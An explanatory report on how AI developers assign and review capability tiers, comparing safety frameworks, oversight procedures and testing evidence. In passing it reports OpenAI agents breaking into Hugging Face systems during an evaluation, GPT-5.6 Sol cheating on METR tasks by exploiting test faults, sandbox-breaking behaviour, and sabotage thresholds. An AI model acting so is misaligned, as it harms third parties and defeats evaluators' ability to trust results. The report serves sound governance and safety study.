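# Who should verify changes in an AI model's capability tier, and what should trigger outside evidence

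## What is a capability tier, and what does a change of tier mean?

A capability tier is the level that an AI developer assigns to a model according to the severe harm the model could enable, such as making a biological weapon or attacking well-defended computer systems. The tier determines which safeguards the developer applies: refusals, monitoring, restricted access, and security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). For example, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, in Critical, its highest cybersecurity tier, where it had never placed a model before. OpenAI made that decision itself, based on benchmark results and expert-led tests, and explained it in a post, *Path to Astra* (2026).

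Developers set out their tiers in published policies called safety frameworks. Each framework centres on capability thresholds, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, describes as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit, with tools but without human help, previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many hardened, critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. A determination is the developer's formal decision that a model has or has not crossed a threshold. Test scores inform it, but OpenAI also leaves room for judgement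 on all the available evidence, including how far the tests can be trusted.

If a model reaches High, the lower of OpenAI's two tiers, OpenAI commits to not deploying it without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the model reaches Critical, OpenAI also commits to such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, because such a model could do damage from inside the company.

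The thresholds apply to a model without its protections, so better refusals can make a model safer to release but do not lower its tier. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses a request for safety reasons, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its main levels by the harm a model could do "absent mitigation measures". This is why OpenAI could call Astra Critical and, in the same post, judge it safe enough to release.

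Companies differ in how firmly they commit to the safeguards that a capability tier calls for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to unilaterally. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. A company can therefore loosen its safeguards without any change in a model's tier.

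### The current tiers

The table condenses the thresholds as OpenAI published them in April 2025, Google DeepMind in April 2026 and Anthropic in July 2026.

| Developer | Tier or threshold | What the model could do | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat; remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks; assist every OpenAI researcher as well as a strong mid-career engineer would | Safeguards before deployment, security controls during development |
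| OpenAI | Critical | Help an expert create a novel biological threat; find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided; automate AI research fully | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Filters on dangerous requests, vetted access, security controls |
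| Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Stand in for the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need | Protections at least as strong, over a wider set of uses |
| Anthropic | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Commit sabotage, from a trusted position, that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Published account of capabilities, monitoring and risk |
| Anthropic | Automated R&D | Replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Security research, logging of all critical AI development, external review |
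| Google DeepMind | Tracked capability levels | Enable weapons attacks with significant but not severe harm; evade basic oversight | Proportionate protections and risk assessments |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Add severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; greatly accelerate or automate AI research | A safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and stronger security for the weights |

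Google DeepMind pairs each critical capability level with a lower "alert threshold", so that a model reaches the threshold first. When a model does, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. The response is usually more protection, but if the model turns out to be far from the level and the risk is acceptable, the company may move the threshold instead.

The labels CB-1 and CB-2 come from Anthropic's documents about individual models. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In the one for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cybersecurity, the field in which OpenAI made its first Critical determination, but Anthropic still restricts its models' cyber abilities.

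OpenAI's entries may soon be out of date. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to revise its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, two weeks before the Astra determination, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way.

### Product names and computing power

Names such as Opus, Sonnet or "Mythos-class" indicate roughly how strong or expensive a model is, but they are not capability tiers. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so they share whatever dangerous abilities that model has. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Different product lines can also share a tier. Anthropic released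 Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

Anthropic's older term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) adds to the confusion because, until October 2024, it referred both to models and to sets of safeguards. Anthropic now uses it only for the safeguards.

A compute threshold instead measures how much computation went into a model. This is a rough guide to when someone should test the model, but it can't reliably predict what the tests will find. In 2024, Anthropic used such a threshold to schedule a comprehensive assessment for every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or every six months of accumulated improvements after initial training. One reason for caution about such measures, given in OpenAI's 2025 framework, is that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities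 with less training than before.

### Four ways a tier can change

The most obvious cause is a change to the model. Further training, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), produces weights that nobody has tested. Google DeepMind compares versions after post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour and skills. It repeats its full assessment if a version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier case that the risk was acceptable. OpenAI presumes that a model it distils or fine-tunes from one below High needs no additional safety measures, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain. This avoids a great deal of testing, but a mistaken "below High" rating can pass to every model derived from the first.

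The tools or computing budget available to a model may also change while its weights stay the same. A model that can run code, use security software and work on a problem for hours may succeed where the bare model fails. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of elicitation (the effort to bring out what a model can do) as a lower bound on the model's ability. It also says that new fine-tuning access, a release of the weights or significant new features can make an old assessment inapplicable. The quality of a tier determination is therefore limited by the tools and computing budget the testers gave the model, and someone else may later build a better setup.

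New evidence can change a model's tier even if the model itself hasn't changed. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote of "preliminary evidence", and on 1 September it made the determination, which it attributed to more evidence and additional evaluations. However, OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training and then continued smaller-scale work, so the model it tested last may not have been exactly the one it tested first.

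Finally, the developer can reword the threshold, as Anthropic did in May 2026 with CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old text covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and the new text covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The same article reports that Anthropic, in its August *Risk Report* (2026), accepts that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but finds that they do not meet the new threshold. ConductAtlas' policy tracker entry *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. That may be right, since the new text is more specific and Anthropic said it aimed to track the danger better. But "significant uplift" sounds very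 close to the old trigger, and a finding of "below CB-2" from before the change does not mean the same as one from after it.

These causes call for different checks. New weights or tools require new tests, while new evidence requires someone to review the old conclusion. Tests can't settle a dispute over a rewording, because the question is whether the new text still identifies the danger. Outsiders can easily spot rewordings, since Anthropic posts marked-up comparisons of most versions of its policy, but only the developer and those it tells know about a change to unreleased weights.

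A threshold can also concern more than a single model. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met its automated R&D threshold, basing the determination "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

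The two statements are compatible because of how Anthropic words the threshold. One way to cross it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to the automation of research. In Anthropic's example, if computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81. This rate describes the progress of a company's research, or of the field's, so no test of a single model could measure it.

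### Evaluation, review and audit

"Independent checking" can mean three different jobs. One is external evaluation, in which outsiders test the model. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Frontier Design and METR (a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do) tested the underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

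In an external review, outsiders judge the developer's own evidence and reasoning. MCNAIR did this for Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. Working from the public evidence, it found that the conclusion depends mostly on the model's failure to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance in red-teaming, exercises in which people try to get dangerous help from a model. A reviewer can reach such a finding without running the model, but must rely on what the developer has chosen to publish unless the developer opens its private files.

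An audit compares a developer's conduct or claims with a stated standard. Anthropic commits to having a third party check, about once a year, whether it has kept the main procedural promises in its policy. The check excludes "substantive outcomes", so a company could pass even if it had placed a model in the wrong tier.

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. It also found that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. An auditor could catch the delay by checking the dates, but judging the effect of weak elicitation takes someone who understands the tests. The weak elicitation also matters far more to the tier, because it could make a model look less capable than it is, though Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

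### What a wrong tier costs

If a model's tier is too low, the model goes without safeguards it needs. When a model's scores stay below the warning levels OpenAI set in advance, OpenAI's internal reviewers may conclude that it is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. At the Critical level, the risk begins before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer was involved. OpenAI believes the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the break-in. On OpenAI's account, this was a case of missing safeguards rather than a misjudged tier, but underrating a model would create the same risk.

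A tier that is too high brings the burdens of strict safeguards without the matching benefit. The safeguards for Astra illustrate the size of those burdens. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks with no apparent link to cybersecurity. Constantin put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also postponed parts of Astra's development and release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it acknowledged that its stricter requirements slow releases and that it had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

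Some of this burden comes from crude safeguards rather than from the tier. Help Net Security reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and the company says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks added no safety.

Developers who cannot tell which side of a threshold a model falls on sometimes choose the stricter side, which is called precautionary classification. Before any of its models had reached High in cybersecurity, OpenAI was planning and evaluating as though each new one could. Google DeepMind, by contrast, considers the drawbacks of excess protection when it decides how much security a level should have. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends security against insiders and well-resourced criminals but nothing stricter. It reasons that society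 can adapt and defend itself if the weights leak, and that the harm stricter security would do to innovation is probably not justified.

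## How do developers decide a model's tier, and who signs off?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, top executives make the final decision about a model's tier. They rely on tests the company arranged and a report its staff wrote. Outsiders may advise, and in one narrow case Anthropic must ask for their review, but neither company gives them a vote. The companies differ more in who can overrule the executives and in when the executives must reassess a model the public is already using.

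### From the tests to the decision

Anthropic publishes its overall judgements in risk reports, which cover every model it has released and some that only its staff use. Version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, sets out the procedure. Anthropic's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report, which discusses whether the company believes it has crossed any capability threshold. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic "will usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans to develop and deploy its models.

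They also propose any changes to the policy, including its thresholds, though the board must approve them. When the text is unclear, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what it means. So the people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold also interpret that threshold and draft its next version.

After approving a report, the two executives send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors. Both bodies must approve the report only if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Requiring more approval here is sensible, since a company in a race has a strong incentive to find the argument convincing. But Anthropic does not say who judges whether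 the argument has played a major role.

Employees provide another check. Anthropic shows the complete report to at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted version to everyone with regular clearance. Before July 2026, all employees with regular clearance were entitled to the complete report, but Anthropic decided that some evidence might be too sensitive to share so widely. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member.

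OpenAI made its Astra determination under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which has more stages. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and compiles the results into a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an assessment by an outside evaluator.

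The group sends its recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person they designate, who makes all final decisions. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and appoints its members to one-year terms. Leadership can act without the group, which OpenAI notes has no ability to "filibuster". The group could record its disagreement with the chief executive but could not block a release.

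The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Anthropic mentions no such power in its policy, but it guarantees that its directors receive every risk report. OpenAI promises its committee only "visibility into processes", so the directors may have to notice a doubtful decision before they can reverse it.

It is less clear who runs OpenAI's tests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. The 2025 framework does not assign the tests to a named team, so a reorganisation would not necessarily breach it. But whoever designs and runs the tests largely determines what the Safety Advisory Group sees.

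Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the February 2025 edition of its framework, when a model reached an alert threshold, the response plan went for approval to "appropriate" corporate bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. All three are internal, and an outsider would struggle to tell who was accountable for a given plan because Google DeepMind did not specify which body had to approve it.

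### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI promised to halt work on a Critical model until it had specified safeguards, but it did not say what standard those safeguards had to meet. Its 2025 framework contains detailed controls for High models but not for Critical ones, and Astra reached the Critical threshold before OpenAI had published a new edition.

The commitment had some effect. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its development over safety concerns for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new framework. But OpenAI decides what a Critical standard contains and when it has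 done enough to resume, and it does not need an outsider to agree.

The newsletter ailabwatch had already criticised this looseness in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It judged the 2025 text clearly better than the previous edition but objected that OpenAI did not say how confident it had to be in its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism applies more strongly to the Critical tier, because OpenAI had not yet described the safeguards for it.

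The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August was still unfinished in the autumn. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was working on a framework to codify this. It described full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November include no new Preparedness Framework.

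On 18 November, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass at each stage, from research to employee use to public release. It wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews the relevant reports for every deployment in scope. OpenAI may have chosen the weaker wording because it now makes many more decisions, including during training, and the group cannot examine them all. If so, it has not explained which decisions the group must review.

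### When outsiders must be involved

Anthropic has to obtain a full external review only when a risk report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research and development. The company announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. In practice, the two executives who approve Anthropic's risk assessments make this decision. A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each make that judgement.

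Anthropic does not have to commission a review if it finds that a model falls just short of the threshold for novel biological weapons, even if it redacts most of the evidence, because that threshold is not part of the definition of "highly capable". It also does not have to commission one for a model that can automate AI research if it publishes nearly everything about that model. The second exemption is easier to defend because outside experts can read the evidence themselves. In the weapons case they could not read most of it, and heavy redaction is likely there because the material is so sensitive.

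The clause also depends on the conclusion that most needs checking, because Anthropic would have no duty to seek a review if it wrongly decided that no model crosses the automated research threshold.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can avoid both problems. Since Anthropic amended its policy in April 2026, the trust has been able to request a public or private external review of all or part of any risk report. This makes the trust the main safeguard against a wrong "no", but it has to suspect the error first, and it works from the report the executives have approved.

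Anthropic seems to promise more in its summary of its plans for the automated research threshold. It says it will publish risk reports "subject to external review by at least one" qualified and disinterested party, and doesn't mention redactions. But it also says the summary is only an overview and adds no separate plans, so the narrower clause presumably applies.

The reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but it must consult the board and get the trust's approval. The reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about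 how Anthropic treated them.

Reviewers have much less influence on the decision. Once the two executives have approved the report, Anthropic gives it to the board. It sends the report to reviewers within a week of that and asks for public comments within another 30 days, so the comments could appear more than a month after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report, and that it may require this later. It does not commit to changing its conclusion if a reviewer disagrees, or even to replying. It also doesn't promise reviewers access to the model, though it expects to spend "some time" answering their questions. A reviewer can spot a weak argument this way, but would find it hard to detect a test that failed to bring out the model's full ability.

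The annual compliance check serves a different purpose. A third party could use it to confirm, for example, that Anthropic published its risk reports on time and sent them to reviewers within a week. Anthropic commits to publishing the results of external reviews but not of this check, and it sets no rules on conflicts of interest for the firm that carries out the check.

OpenAI has no equivalent of Anthropic's mandatory review. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it will work with third parties to evaluate a model if it deems that the deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". It attaches similar conditions to outside tests of its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to hear independent experts, whose views form one part of the evidence. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements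 in California and the European Union. Under that document, too, OpenAI "may" seek input from outside evaluators. OpenAI could therefore move a model from High to Critical, or decide against doing so, without consulting anyone outside the company and still comply with both documents.

OpenAI does more than its frameworks require. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026. Depending on the assessment, these organisations can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's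 own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. More fundamentally, none of the four organisations has the job of deciding whether a model belongs in High or Critical. Their assignments concern how models behave and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.

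### What happens after release

Anthropic has the clearest duty to revisit models it has already released. It must publish a risk report covering all publicly deployed models every three to six months. However, a report can be up to 30 days out of date when it is published. A model released just after one report's cutoff could therefore wait about seven months to appear in the next, though it will usually have a system card in the meantime.

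Anthropic must reassess the risk but need not retest the model. It must include evaluation results for each model, though it sets no interval for running new evaluations and may analyse similar models together. It could meet the requirement by combining old test results with new reasoning. That would be enough if only the company's understanding of a threat had changed, but it would reveal little if better tools had made the model more capable since the last tests.

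Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis in two situations. One is when it publicly releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than any model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The analysis can appear in a system card. This rule applies to newly deployed models, so new tools that make an old model more dangerous do not clearly trigger it.

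The other situation concerns models in use inside the company. If Anthropic determines that such a model could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis. Anthropic sets no deadline for the determination itself. If staff started using a model on 1 March and Anthropic reached its determination on 1 May, the analysis would be due on 31 May, three months after the model went into use. However, Anthropic's next risk report must explain how it decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable, so a slow determination should at least come to light later.

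The *Preparedness Framework* makes a new assessment depend on whether a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a threshold that safeguards don't yet cover. OpenAI sets no schedule for retesting unchanged models. It promises to follow advances in elicitation and reassess its evaluations "as needed", but this applies to the design of the tests and doesn't require anyone to run them on models already in use. OpenAI will also review whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working. That review would catch a broken filter, but it might not catch a model whose tier was too low from the start.

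The *Frontier Governance Framework* partly fills this gap for models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI will reassess a model and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. The framework's examples are further training, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update.

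OpenAI can skip that update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The second exception is odd, because a plan to release a new model doesn't make the old one any safer, and people may go on using the old one for months. The first is more reasonable, but OpenAI can only know that capabilities are unchanged if it has tested them recently. It says that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests for this purpose.

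Google DeepMind focuses on new versions, where capabilities are most likely to have changed, but the company itself judges which gains are "material".

### The other developers

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* date from February 2025, and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* from August 2025. These versions, which the companies may have revised since, appear below alongside the three frameworks already described.

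| Developer | Who decides | What prompts another look | Outside input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A risk report every three to six months; release of a significantly more capable model | Full review if a report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted, or if the trust asks |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designated person; the board can reverse | A deployment or update that could plausibly reach a new threshold | Tests if OpenAI deems them warranted and they are available and feasible |
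| Google DeepMind | Internal councils (2025 edition) | A materially more capable version | May consult outside bodies, including governments (2025 edition) |
| Meta | A leadership team | Periodic exercises to identify new threats | Outside experts may help to identify threats |
| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Tests for early signs of dangerous abilities, at least every six months | Qualified outside experts, as appropriate |
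| Amazon | Senior leadership | A major update that could meaningfully raise capabilities | Outside specialists may take part in red-teaming |
| xAI | "Risk owners" responsible for particular dangers | Regular review of whether its benchmarks are adequate | May share unredacted information with qualified red teams or government agencies |

Microsoft's six-month interval applies to the tests themselves, while Anthropic's applies to reports and OpenAI's applies to deciding whether to update a report.

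The firmest promises in the frameworks are about procedure. Anthropic must publish its risk reports on time and show them to its board, its trust and at least 200 employees. OpenAI must test each covered model before deployment and send the results to its Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders with access to the records could check fairly easily whether the companies had kept these promises. Promises that depend on a model's abilities usually contain a phrase such as "if we determine" or "if we deem". A company that underestimates a model can therefore keep its promises and still miss the step that might have exposed the mistake.

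### Why the companies keep the decision

Anthropic's most direct reason is that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing risk reports, and it treats external review as an experiment. OpenAI implies something similar when it makes outside testing depend on availability. The shortage is real, but it is a weaker excuse than it was, because governments and non-profits already test frontier models before release, and OpenAI found four organisations willing to work inside the company. A rule that requires outside review only where a qualified reviewer exists would also give new reviewers a reason to form.

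Another reason is that nobody can yet specify a test that settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It argued that fixed tests may miss new risks or flag risks too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritise frequent testing over better methods. An outside body with a rigid checklist could bring back both problems.

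Yet the same uncertainty makes independent judgement more valuable. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its AI research threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It acknowledges in its current policy that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Who makes a decision matters more when it depends on judgement rather than a score, especially if that person also has a product to release.

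Anthropic's reasons for redacting reports include trade secrets, legal restrictions and details that could help someone cause harm. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they do not rule out private review under a duty of confidentiality, which Anthropic already arranges with its external reviewers.

Companies can also decide faster than outsiders. OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, and first warned of this the next day. Waiting 30 days for comments, as Anthropic's procedure allows, might have delayed stricter safeguards. Speed is therefore a strong reason to let a company raise a tier on its own. It is a weaker reason to let a company lower a tier or leave it unchanged, because stricter safeguards can stay in place while someone checks.

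Anthropic also argues that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. This explains why it will not bind itself to every safeguard it recommends for the industry. The argument has much less bearing on who should determine the tier, since a company could accept an outsider's finding on what a model can do and still decide for itself how to respond.

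Anthropic writes that the best system would probably have third parties govern all the relevant developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do some of this work by voluntary agreement until governments set up such a system.

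## What evidence can show that a model is above or below a threshold?

It is easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended practice network even once, and the testers confirm that it had no help and did not exploit a fault in the test, they have shown that it has the ability. If it fails, they know only that it failed with the prompts, tools, computing power and time they gave it. A finding that the model is below the threshold must hold for every setup a determined user might build, and testers can try only a few of them.

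One success rarely establishes a model's tier, because thresholds describe more than single tasks. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to many hardened systems, so one working attack on one system doesn't meet it. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns how much a model helps people with basic technical training, which requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

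An industry report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), describes how developers try to show that a model is below a threshold with a manageable amount of work. The easiest way is to compare it with an older model that the developer already considers safe. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks, for example, it is probably no more dangerous. When that comparison is inconclusive, developers can look for a step that stops most would-be attackers, such as skilled laboratory work, and test whether the model helps people past it. If they can't find a step that would still stop attackers who use the model, they can simulate a large part of the attack from start to finish.

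A developer can compare a small model with a stronger one that it has already judged safe, but it has no such model to compare with its strongest one. The bottleneck argument works only if the experts picked a step that attackers cannot avoid.

### How many failures are enough?

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

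(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten failures in a row are compatible with a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time. Ruling out a 10% success rate at 95% confidence takes 29 consecutive failures, since 0.9^28 is about 0.052 and 0.9^29 is about 0.047. Ruling out 5% takes 59, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

Low success rates matter when an attacker can easily try again. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If each failure alerts the defenders or wastes months of laboratory work, a 10% success rate is much less useful to the attacker. Testers should therefore decide which success rate would be dangerous before they decide how many runs to do.

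A single success in ten runs proves that the model can do the task but gives only a rough idea of how often it will succeed. The one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is about 0.5%.

This calculation accounts only for chance. If the testers wrote a poor prompt or withheld a useful tool, all 299 runs share the same flaw, and more runs will not reveal it. Refusals cause a similar problem, because a model that declines a request may still be able to fulfil it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises testers to distinguish refusals from a lack of ability.

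### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored automatically. Developers can run one quickly on every version of a model, so benchmarks are useful for detecting changes and deciding which models need closer study. They are much less useful for determining a model's tier, because answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it.

A common problem is contamination, in which a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. This mainly weakens evidence that a model is above a threshold. Failure on questions the model may already have seen is, if anything, stronger evidence that it lacks the ability.

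A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Saturation mainly weakens the case that a model is below a threshold, because the developer can no longer point to low scores to rule out a danger. High scores alone do not show that the danger is real. The usual remedy is a harder benchmark, and until one exists the developer may have to choose a tier as a precaution.

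METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, illustrates both the value and the limits of automatic scoring. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues defined it as the length of task, measured by how long it typically takes humans, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a range of tasks, records how often the model succeeds at each, and fits a curve to find the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. In March 2025 the leading models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and that horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

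The method needs some tasks that the model fails. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The lower end is still informative because it puts the model well ahead of its predecessors from a year earlier. The upper end is so high that it does little to rule out a dangerous ability.

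The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January and measured 14 models again, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals. Even so, if a developer had set a threshold at a particular number of hours, a model could have crossed it without changing.

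### The three time horizons of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The model's test result depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
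|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure may underrate the model, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

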